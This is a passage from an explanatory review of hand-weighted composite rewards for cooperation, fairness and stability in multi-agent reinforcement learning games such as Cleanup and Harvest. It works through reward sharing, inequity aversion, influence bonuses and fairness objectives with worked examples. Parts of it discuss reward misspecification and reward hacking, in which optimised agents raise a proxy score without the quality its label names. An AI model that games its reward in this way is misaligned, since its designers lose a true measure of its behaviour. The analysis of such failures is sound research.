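# Hand-designed proxy rewards for cooperation and fairness in multi-agent simulations

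## What is a composite reward, and what does it stand in for?

A composite reward is a single number that combines several measures, usually as a weighted sum. Designers of multi-agent simulations use one when they want agents to cooperate, share fairly or keep the peace but can't measure those things directly. Each term is a proxy, a quantity the simulation can calculate. It stands in for the true objective, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down as a measure. A term labelled "fairness", for example, usually measures how far apart the agents' scores are.

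Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which for agent $i$ over $T$ steps is $R^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t$. Learning algorithms usually discount later rewards in this sum by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

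With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, in which all the agents act at each step, their joint action changes the state, and each agent gets its own reward. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) separates team settings, where every agent receives the same reward, from mixed-motive settings, where rewards are individual and interests partly conflict. Mixed-motive games give rise to social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

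### Cleanup and Harvest

Two such games have become standard. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules for both. Five agents move on a grid, and each sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. It can also fine another agent, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

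In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away supplies the water. As waste builds up in the river, fewer apples grow, and above a saturation level none do. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can collect apples until one leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, so as long as others clean, an agent gets more reward by staying in the field.

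In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. When an agent leaves the last few apples in a patch, most of the benefit goes to other agents.

Hughes and colleagues checked that Harvest and Cleanup are social dilemmas. Nobody can derive cooperative and selfish policies for such games by hand, so they changed the rules for some agents to produce each kind. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperative by barring them from picking in thin patches. In Cleanup, they made some agents selfish by removing their ability to clean, and made the others cooperative by giving them a small group reward. They then plotted average returns against the number of cooperators. To count as a social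 dilemma, a game had to give agents higher returns when everyone cooperated than when everyone was selfish, and higher returns than a lone cooperator gets when everyone else exploits it. A selfish agent also had to earn more than a cooperative one when few others cooperated, when many did, or both. Both games met these conditions.

Agents that learn only from the apples they collect themselves do badly in both games. The clearest evidence comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the commons game that Harvest descends from. Apples regrow by the same kind of rule in that game, but its beam removes the target for 25 steps instead of fining it. For roughly the first 900 training episodes, the agents wandered about and collected plenty of apples. Then they got better at picking and began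 to exhaust the supply. At the low point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random.

Agents have little reason to hold back, partly because one agent's restraint achieves little if the rest keep picking, and partly because future apples are discounted. Perolat and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so an apple 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of an apple now. Even an agent that could foresee a collapse that far off would have little reason to avoid it.

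### Adding terms to the reward

The obvious repair is to pay every agent the group's total. Hughes and colleagues reject it because of the "lazy agent" problem: an agent can collect the shared reward while others do the work, and the shared number carries no information about who earned it. So designers keep the agent's own reward and add to it. The general form is

$$\hat r^{\,i}_t = r^{\,i}_t + w_c\,c^{\,i}_t + w_f\,f^{\,i}_t + w_h\,h^{\,i}_t .$$

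Here $r$ is the game's own reward to agent $i$ at step $t$. The term $c$ is labeled cooperation, and in Cleanup it might count the waste cells the agent removes. The term $f$ is labeled fairness, and is perhaps minus the gap between the agent's earnings and the others'. The term $h$ is labeled stability, and is perhaps minus the number of fines. The weights set how much each term is worth relative to the game's reward, so a $w_c$ of 0.1 makes ten cleaned cells worth one apple. Inequity aversion, a penalty for having less or more than others, fits this form with two fairness terms and no cooperation or stability term.

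Reward shaping adds extra reward to the task's own to guide learning. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* that only a small class of shaped rewards provably leaves the best policy for the true objective unchanged. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) lists reward shaping as one way to get fairness, alongside explicit fairness constraints and objectives built on a welfare function, which combines all agents' returns into one number.

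Failure under selfish rewards explains why designers add an extra signal, but they use several terms because one measure rarely covers everything they mean. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes fairness as often orthogonal to cooperation and efficiency, since it concerns how the returns are distributed rather than how large they are. A reward for cooperation or efficiency can therefore leave fairness unchanged, and vice versa.

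A recent hand-weighted reward shows how the terms pile up. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) trains agents that run a network of service centres, each facing the demand of one region. All agents share the reward

$$R_t = w_1\, q^{\min}_t - w_2\, G_t - w_3 \max\{0,\ \phi - Q_t\},$$

where $q^{\min}$ is the fraction of demand met at the worst-served centre, $G$ the average deviation of the centres from their mean, $Q$ the fraction of demand met across the network, and $\phi$ a minimum standard for $Q$. Take two centres with equal demand, and set all weights to 1. If they meet 90% and 50% of demand, the first two terms give 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If they both meet 30%, the same terms give 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. The reward so far cannot tell a decent, uneven service from a uniformly bad one. The last term is there to stop exactly that: with $\phi$ at 0.7 it takes nothing from the uneven network and 0.4 from the bad one.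 In composites of this kind, a term is often a patch on what another term would let through.

### The four usual outcome measures

Most of the measures that go into these sums, or that researchers use to judge the result, trace back to Perolat and colleagues. Efficiency is the group's total return per time step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right].$$

(Their prose calls it an average over players, but the formula divides by steps.) The equality measure is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, of the agents' returns:

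$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}} |R^i - R^j|}{N \cdot R^{\text{total}}},$$

where the sum takes each pair of agents once and $R^{\text{total}}$ is the return of the whole group.

Suppose four agents end an episode with returns of 25, 5, 5 and 5 apples. Three pairs differ by 20 and the other three don't differ, so the numerator is 60. The denominator is 4 × 40 = 160, so equality is 1 − 60/160 = 0.625. If each agent instead has a return of 10, every difference is 0 and equality is 1. The total is 40 apples in both cases, so efficiency is the same.

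Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect reward:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right].$$

Steady picking over 1,000 steps gives a value near 500, and a group that strips the map early scores far lower. Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning not serving a time-out:

$$P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{T},$$

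where $Z$ is the number of steps that agents spend in time-out over the episode, added up across the group. With four agents and 1,000 steps, a single 25-step time-out lowers peace from 4 to 3.975. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues use a different fourth measure, the number of waste cells cleaned. It also goes by the letter $P$, which invites confusion.

The measures can move in opposite directions. In the commons game, after the collapse, the agents learned to tag rivals and take their apples. Peace then fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels, because fewer agents were in play and the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the final policies were much less sustainable. A composite that weighted peace heavily would have penalised the tagging that sustained the apple stock.

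Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures because they thought no single number could adequately track a group with mixed incentives. A composite reward combines the measures back into one number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) shows what this can hide. Gallego had language models write programs to control ten agents, then revise them after seeing the results. In this variant of Cleanup, cleaning carries a reward penalty of 1, so a group can clean too little (few apples) or too much (wasted effort), and both mistakes can produce the same average reward. Low sustainability marks the first mistake and low equality the second. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given all four measures beside the reward, its programs reached an average efficiency of 2.75, against 1.79 with the reward alone. The ranges overlapped, and each condition had only three independent runs. Gallego still instructed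 the model to maximise reward, so the measures helped as a diagnosis, and the result is only weak support for making them the target.

### Three uses of one number

The simplest way to use a composite reward is to train each agent on it, as *CoRe-MARL* does. The formula can also be nonlinear. For positive returns, Wei and colleagues combine all agents' returns as $\left(\sum_j w_j (R^j)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$. This is a weighted sum at $\rho = 1$, and as $\rho$ falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest return.

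A composite can also be the objective of a central planner, while the agents pursue their own rewards. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy whose agents want coins and dislike labour. A planner learns to set their income tax, and one of its two objectives is equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins. Unlike Perolat's equality measure, this one multiplies the Gini coefficient by $N/(N-1)$, so that the score reaches zero when one agent owns everything. Holdings of 25, 5, 5 and 5 coins score 0.5 on this measure and 0.625 on Perolat's. Equality figures from the two lines of work are not comparable, especially with few agents.

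Recent simulations with language-model agents use a composite score to choose the agents' rules, without training the agents. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) places six agents on a small grid, where they gather materials for team projects while an overseer eliminates four of them. The score is $\max(0,\ 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$, where $P$ now means productivity, $V$ the share of agents alive at the end and $C$ the frequency of aggressive acts. A language model proposes changes to the written rules over 30 rounds, and the rules with the highest score are selected. *Internal vs. External* (2026) uses the same weights in three environments but defines productivity and conflict differently in each. A composite can also simply rank systems, as in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), which multiplies one minus the Gini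 coefficient by return on investment to compare language models that hand out tasks.

Optimisation changes the agents' policies in training, the tax schedule under a planner, and the text of the rules in selection. The risk is the same in all three cases, because each involves a search for whatever raises the composite reward.

### A wrong weight and a wrong proxy

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. A composite reward can get the ranking wrong in two different ways.

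Suppose the score is the total return plus $w$ times the equality measure, and the designer prefers returns of (10, 10, 10, 10) to (30, 6, 6, 6). The even outcome scores $40 + w$ and the uneven one $48 + 0.625w$. With $w = 10$, the uneven outcome scores higher, 54.25 to 50, so the weight is too low. Raising it to $w = 30$ corrects the ranking, and the even outcome scores higher, 70 to 66.75.

Now suppose the designer wants the agents to share the cleaning in Cleanup. In one episode, four agents take turns cleaning the river and pick ten apples each. In another, one agent does all the cleaning, and all four still pick ten each. Total and equality are the same in both episodes, so no value of $w$ can separate them. The fault is in the proxy itself, and tuning $w$ can't fix it.

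Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested both kinds of error in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulations (road traffic, epidemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game), trained agents on each, and evaluated the agents on each simulation's designated true reward. The true reward fell in one of the four cases with a wrong weight. It fell in three of the four cases that captured a concept with the wrong quantity, for instance when average speed replaced commuting time, and in the only case that measured the right thing over too small an area. Nine hand-built cases, none of them a social dilemma, are weak evidence for a general rule. The count may also understate the harm from wrong weights. In the Atari game, longer training on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward too, though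 Pan and colleagues list that case as harmless.

Reducing the weight on a wrong proxy does not always make it safe either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to the goal makes it optimal to stay there forever. A reward for cleaning in Cleanup has the same structure, since clean water matters only for the apples it brings, but whether an agent would stay at the river depends on the parameter values.

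The test of a composite reward is whether behaviour optimised for it shows the quality its label names, judged by evidence other than the score itself. The cleanest version is Pan and colleagues' protocol, which trains on the proxy and evaluates on a separate true objective, but that objective has to be written down first. A weaker version computes the outcome measures on the game's original rewards even when training used altered ones, as *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) does for Harvest with 12 agents. In Kumar and colleagues' simulation, the winning rules scored 0.556, against 0.249 for a human-written set instructing agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. Because the search was looking for high-scoring rules, that gap is evidence that the search worked, but it doesn't establish whether the winning society was also more cooperative.

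## Do rewards for helping others produce cooperation?

Designers reward cooperation in four common ways. They give every agent the team's total reward, add a share of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, penalise differences between agents' rewards, or reward an agent for changing what others do. Each method has raised the group's total reward in at least one experiment. But a group in the game Cleanup can collect many apples either because everyone takes turns cleaning the river or because two agents clean for the whole episode and get no apples. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by recording who cleaned and who got the apples, and some recorded only the apples.

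### One reward for the whole team

A team reward can produce "lazy agents" because it rewards every agent for what any one of them does. Suppose one agent picks an apple while another stands still. Both receive a reward of 1, and each agent's learning algorithm makes the action it just took more likely, so the idle agent learns to stand still. Du and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, and Hughes and colleagues, citing Sunehag and colleagues, add that it gets worse as the group grows.

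Wei and colleagues used a team reward as a baseline in a two-agent version of Cleanup, giving each agent the average of both rewards. They made the game harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. In all ten trials, one agent did the cleaning and the other almost never cleaned. The pair collected 50% more reward than selfish agents did but shared it far less evenly. The equality measure was 0.06 for the pair, compared with 0.34 for selfish agents. On Wei and colleagues' scale, 0 means one agent has everything, so 0.06 corresponds to a split of about 97 to 3.

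The agent that didn't clean was picking apples, which is also necessary, so "lazy" is the wrong word for it. Under a team reward, it makes no difference which agent eats the apples, so training doesn't push the agents to swap roles. Selfish agents also settled into one cleaner and one picker in all ten trials. The team reward made the cleaner clean more but didn't change the division of labour.

### A share of the others' rewards

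A designer can also keep each agent's own reward and add a fraction of what the others earn. The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the fraction has to be. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

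Each agent's reward can be its own payoff plus $w$ times the other agent's. Against a cooperator, cooperating then brings $3 + 3w$ and defecting brings 5, so cooperating is better when $w > 2/3$. Against a defector, cooperating brings $5w$ and defecting brings $1 + w$, so cooperating is better when $w > 1/4$. $w$ must therefore exceed 2/3 for cooperation to be the best move whatever the other agent does.

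When $w$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. If each agent settles on one move, the only stable outcomes are the two in which one agent defects and exploits the other's cooperation. Setting $w$ to 0.5 therefore produces one defector and one cooperator with no incentive to switch, not the partial cooperation from both agents that a designer might expect.

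Even a large $w$ can fail to produce cooperation if exploitation yields a higher total payoff than mutual cooperation. When $w$ is 1, each agent's reward is the total payoff. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 7, mutual cooperation totals 6 and one agent exploiting the other totals 7, so the reward is highest when one agent gets everything. Cleanup can have this structure because an agent that stays at the river doesn't lose time walking to the orchard and back. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) argues more generally that uncalibrated altruism can conflict with the fairness that stable cooperation needs.

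In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained five agents, each on its own reward plus $w$ times the sum of the others' rewards, and searched values of $w$ from 0 to 2. The group's total reward rose in both Cleanup and Harvest, and the best value of $w$ was 0.85 in each. But equality was extremely low. In Cleanup, they found no solution with a total above 20 in which every agent had a return above zero.

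The trained reward doesn't show this inequality. Suppose one agent cleans while four others pick 50 apples each. With $w$ at 0.85, the cleaner's trained reward is 0.85 × 200 = 170, and each picker's is 50 + 0.85 × 150 = 177.5. The five trained rewards are nearly equal, although the cleaner has no apples. Jaques and colleagues noticed the problem because they also looked at the game's own rewards. They didn't report who cleaned in these runs, so the agents with nothing could have been hard-working cleaners or lazy agents in the original sense.

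*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested reward-sharing agents, which received their own reward plus a multiple of the others' average recent earnings. In Cleanup with five agents, the group collected 1,530 apples per episode, compared with 248 for selfish agents. The poorest agent ended with nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, the group's total was 657, compared with 211 for selfish agents, but one agent took about 560 of that. The poorest agent's return fell from 28 to below 1.

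Their third game, Escape Room, shows the same thing. Five agents can leave through a door that opens only when at least three of them pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling and gains 10 for leaving. Selfish agents never learned to pull. Reward-sharing agents reached the best possible total, 17, with two agents at +10 and three at −1, and the same three pulled the lever in every episode. The reward succeeded completely if the designer wanted the highest total, but it failed if the designer wanted agents to share the burden, and the total doesn't show how the burden was divided.

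### Inequity aversion in the prisoner's dilemma

Inequity aversion targets the gap directly. For two agents, the reward is

$$u_i = r_i - \alpha \max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \beta \max(r_i - r_j,\,0),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on being behind (disadvantageous inequity) and $\beta$ the weight on being ahead (advantageous inequity). In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator is 5 ahead, so defecting brings $5 - 5\beta$ where cooperating brings 3. With $\beta$ above 0.4, the temptation to exploit is gone.

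Against a defector, though, cooperating brings $-5\alpha$ and defecting brings 1. Defecting is better for every value of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Both agents receive the same payoff there, so the penalty for inequality is zero. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the reward of whichever agent cooperates first. The table lists one agent's reward under the two schemes.

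| Own move | Other's move | Game payoff | Sharing, $w = 0.5$ | Sharing, $w = 0.7$ | Inequity aversion, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 |

Exploitation remains stable when reward sharing has too small a weight. Under inequity aversion, an outcome in which all agents receive equally low rewards remains stable. Both failures occur in the larger games.

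### The 2018 experiments

In a Markov game, agents earn rewards at different times, so comparing rewards step by step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a smoothed reward trace, a running sum in which older rewards fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how fast the trace fades. The reward for agent $i$ among $N$ agents is then

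$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0).$$

The preprint and the published version of the paper both misprint the last term. They have $e_j$ where $e_i$ belongs, so the term compares agent $j$ with itself. The form above matches the paper's own equation for games without states, and Mohamed and colleagues print the same form.

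Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe everyone's trace. In a sweep over weights, they got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. This $\beta$ is far below the 0.4 that the prisoner's dilemma requires, but weights from a one-step game don't carry over to a game with traces, because each apple counts toward the penalty at many steps. Suppose a trace fades by 5% per step. One apple adds 1 to the trace immediately, 0.95 at the next step, and so on, for a sum of 20. An agent that is ahead of everyone loses 0.05 times that, or 1, which cancels the apple's whole value (slightly less with discounting).

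In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the advantageous penalty collected much more than selfish groups, with two agents consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. The disadvantageous penalty gave no improvement. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since cleaning makes apples for others, but fining a free rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

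The pattern reversed in Harvest. The advantageous penalty helped a little, and the disadvantageous one helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for overpicking. An agent can shrink its disadvantageous penalty by lowering a rival's reward as well as by raising its own. With two agents, $\alpha$ at 5 and a rival four apples ahead on the traces, the penalty is 20 per step. Fining the rival takes 1 from the agent's own reward and 50 from the rival's trace, which removes the penalty at once. The group ate more apples over the episode, but the fines used up so much reward that Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient".

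They isolated the two tendencies in two-agent games. In one, an agent that held all the apples could press a button to send them to the other agent. Agents with the advantageous penalty did so significantly more often than selfish agents, although they could only lose apples by it. In another, the agent with fewer apples could press a button to remove the other agent's uncollected apples. Agents with the disadvantageous penalty did so even though they gained no apples.

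When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the advantageous form no longer helped in Cleanup, and the disadvantageous form no longer helped in Harvest. This supports their view that inequity aversion works as an early warning. Overpicking creates a gap in earnings immediately, hundreds of steps before it hurts the group.

They also offer a simple account of why the advantageous penalty works only when enough agents cooperate. Suppose defecting earns $d$ in the short run, cooperating earns a smaller amount $c$, and $x$ of the $N$ agents cooperate. A defector then earns $(d-c)x/N$ more than the group's average. A penalty of $\beta$ times that difference outweighs the gain from defecting, $d-c$, only when $x/N$ exceeds $1/\beta$. (Their appendix swaps the letters $\alpha$ and $\beta$.) With an effective weight of 2, more than half the group must cooperate. This fits their finding that agents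 with the advantageous penalty are easy to exploit and succeed only in large enough numbers.

The Cleanup result is fairly good evidence of cooperation because Hughes and colleagues measured how much waste the agents cleaned, which doesn't enter the reward. Equality is weaker evidence because the penalty trains agents to reduce inequality. Only two of the five agents cleaned steadily, which falls short of everyone doing a share.

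### Inequity aversion under newer tests

Mohamed and colleagues reran this reward with a newer learning algorithm and a full view of the map. They tuned each method on three training runs, then trained it from scratch in eight more. They also tried agents that cannot observe anyone else's reward. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then uses what it learned to estimate others' rewards from what it sees happening to them. The table gives their results for five agents in Cleanup.

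| Agents | Apples per episode | Poorest agent's return | Cleaning by the two poorest (equal split: 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | not reported |
| Reward sharing, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 96% |
| Reward sharing, estimated rewards, in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 89% |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | not reported |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 51% |

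Inequity aversion with true rewards still beat selfish learning comfortably, so this part of the 2018 result holds up. But the method was fragile, because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents stopped eating, and the groups harvested nothing in any tuning run. Everyone was then equal at zero, which is the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma's second equilibrium. Tuning therefore settled on a weak penalty.

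The look-ahead in the last row addresses this misjudgement by adding to each agent's trace an estimate of what that agent is about to earn, so a cleaner no longer counts as poor. In Cleanup it doubled the group's total, and the agents shared the cleaning much more evenly. This is the best evidence so far that a fairness penalty can lead agents to share work as well as apples. But when Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent to a 15-by-15 window, the look-ahead failed because the window shows only part of the map. Inequity-averse agents responded to gaps that weren't there, and their cooperation collapsed.

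In the 2018 set-up, the inequity penalty made one agent in five useful for policing the others. That result did not carry over in Harvest. Seven inequity-averse agents with true rewards finished with a mean total of −1,935, and only fines can make a total negative. The runs varied so much (the 95% interval is ±4,576) that the mean is a poor guide to a typical run, but the agents either almost stopped harvesting or kept firing at each other. The number of agents, the map, the view and the learning algorithm all differ from the 2018 set-up, and nobody has established which of these differences matter.

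Mohamed and colleagues included a control that would be useful in other studies. They multiplied a selfish agent's own reward by a constant, without adding any information about other agents. In Harvest, this raised the total from 211 to 302 and gave the poorest agent a higher return than any social reward did. Some of the gain that a study attributes to altruism could therefore come from a larger reward signal, and a comparison with plain selfish agents cannot rule that out.

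### Joining altruism and fairness

If sharing produces work without fairness, and inequity aversion risks fairness without work, the natural step is to combine them. Wei and colleagues do this with what they call an altruistic and fairness preference. (They posted the paper in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference reference, so the experiments may be several years old.) For two agents with positive returns, the nonlinear formula introduced earlier becomes

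$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ measures selfishness, so a lower value means more altruism, and a lower $\rho$ means a stronger preference for equality. At $\rho = 1$ the formula ignores inequality and becomes plain reward sharing, although the paper's text gives this value as 0. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to returns instead of single rewards, so agents respond to expected future earnings, and they treat negative returns separately.

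The Cleanup reward uses $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, which puts more weight on the other agent's return than on the agent's own. The exponent is needed to keep training from pushing an agent to give everything away. Suppose two agents can either get returns of 10 each or split them 20 and 0. Under plain sharing with the same $\alpha$, the agent with nothing scores 0.7 × 20 = 14, more than the 10 it gets from an equal split, so training would favor giving everything away. With $\rho$ at 0.2, the same agent scores about 3.4 and the one with 20 scores about 0.05, so both do better with the equal split, which still gives each a score of 10.

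Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents and recorded cleaning separately from reward. Evenness of cleaning is the equality measure applied to each agent's number of cleaning actions, so it is 0 when one agent does all the cleaning.

| Reward | Apples and fines, net, per step | Equality of rewards | Cleaning actions per step | Evenness of cleaning | Trials in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
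| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Team average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

(The paper's table prints one figure too many in its row for the altruism and fairness reward. These readings are the ones that fit its text.)

The inequity-averse pairs shared rewards fairly well but cleaned no more than selfish agents did. Wei and colleagues found that the free rider was mostly letting the cleaner have some apples. This was a modest success, and an equality score without the cleaning counts would have overstated it.

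Increasing the altruism parameter made the agents clean more and share the cleaning more evenly, until extreme altruism made both the rewards and the cleaning very unequal. Increasing the fairness parameter also made them share the cleaning more evenly, but left the total amount about the same. These separate effects support the design more convincingly than the main comparison with the inequity-averse baseline does. The new reward is forward-looking and the baseline is backward-looking, so the difference between their scores cannot be attributed entirely to combining altruism with fairness.

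The results have other limits. With the normal cleaning beam, both agents cleaned in only six of ten trials, compared with three for inequity aversion. In Harvest, agents with the combined reward earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents, but Wei and colleagues trained each method there with the same single random seed. When they used five agents in Harvest and varied only the fairness parameter, even an extreme setting didn't fully prevent the drop in performance. The main Cleanup result comes from pairs of agents, in which only one can free ride at a time.

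The two Cleanup studies also reached different results on specialisation. In Wei and colleagues' pairs, one cleaner and one picker collected far less than two part-time cleaners. Mohamed and colleagues' groups of five collected the most when they split into cleaners and eaters, and about 12% less when they shared the work. So a designer who wants shared labour may or may not have to accept a lower total, depending on the size of the group and how hard the cleaning is.

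### Paying for influence

Jaques and colleagues tried something less direct. Each agent receives a weighted sum of the game's reward and a bonus for causing other agents to change what they do. To calculate the bonus for agent $k$, they take the probabilities of agent $j$'s next action given what $k$ actually did. They then work out what those probabilities would be on average over everything $k$ might have done instead. The bonus is the difference between the two distributions, summed over the other agents:

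$$c^k_t = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a^j_t \mid a^k_t, s^j_t)\;\big\|\;p(a^j_t \mid s^j_t)\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $s^j_t$ is what agent $j$ can see.

Suppose agent $j$ goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 when $k$ moves toward it and 0.1 when $k$ stays put, and $k$ does each half the time. The average is 0.5, and the bonus is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If $j$ ignores $k$, the bonus is 0. If $j$ instead flees the orchard with probability 0.9 when $k$ approaches and 0.1 when $k$ stays put, the bonus is again 0.37. Guiding another agent to food and scaring it off earn the same bonus because the formula measures how much behaviour changes, not whether the change helps. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents might influence each other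 in non-cooperative ways.

The influence bonus mostly worked well in these experiments. In one Cleanup group, the agent with the bonus learned to move only when apples were available, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their own view. In a separate test, an agent that could free another from a box did so in 88% of episodes with the bonus and never without it. But opening the box was both the most helpful move and the most influential one, so we can't tell from this test whether the agent learned to help or only to influence.

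A second version gives the bonus only for influence through messages. The listening agent chooses its actions using only the game's reward, so it has no reason to react to a message that doesn't help it. This prevents much of the potential harmful influence. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues caution that honesty is beneficial here because the agents meet repeatedly, and may not be in one-off encounters. In a third version, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and uses those predictions to calculate its own bonus.

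| Reward | Cleanup, group total | Harvest, group total |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues' result) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat selfish learning. Jaques and colleagues say that their versions surpassed inequity aversion. At least one version did in each game, but no single version did in both. The totals count only the game's own rewards, so they are at least separate from the bonus being tested.

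These results are still group totals, which can mislead. In Harvest, if one agent never learns to pick apples, the others face less competition, the apples last longer and the total becomes very high. Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs, which they describe as following Hughes and colleagues' practice. They also multiplied the total by the equality measure, and the influence agents still scored higher. Neither figure shows who cleaned the river, so the Cleanup gains could come from shared work or from one agent getting better at directing another that always cleans.

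## Do fairness terms produce fair outcomes?

A fairness term increases when the agents' returns are more even, or when the poorest agents have more. Different formulas rank the same outcomes differently, so which outcome counts as fairest depends on the formula chosen.

### What each objective ranks first

The simplest option is a Gini penalty, which subtracts the Gini coefficient from the score or, equivalently, adds the equality measure. The penalty depends only on proportions, so four agents with 1 apple each receive the same penalty as four agents with 100 each.

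A designer can instead reward the group for the return of the member who earns least, $\min_i R^i$. The other agents' returns affect this reward only if they change the minimum.

The generalised Gini function is a compromise. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by sorting the returns from lowest to highest and weighting the low ones more:

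$$G_w = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k R^{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_N .$$

Here $R^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest return. Equal weights would give the total, and putting all the weight on $w_1$ would give the worst-off agent's return.

Proportional fairness maximises the product of the returns or, equivalently, the sum of their logarithms. Doubling a poor agent's return then counts as much as doubling a rich agent's. Alpha-fairness generalises this with a parameter $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in inequity aversion):

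$$\sum_i U_\alpha(R^i), \qquad U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \ \text{ for } \alpha \neq 1, \qquad U_1(x) = \ln x .$$

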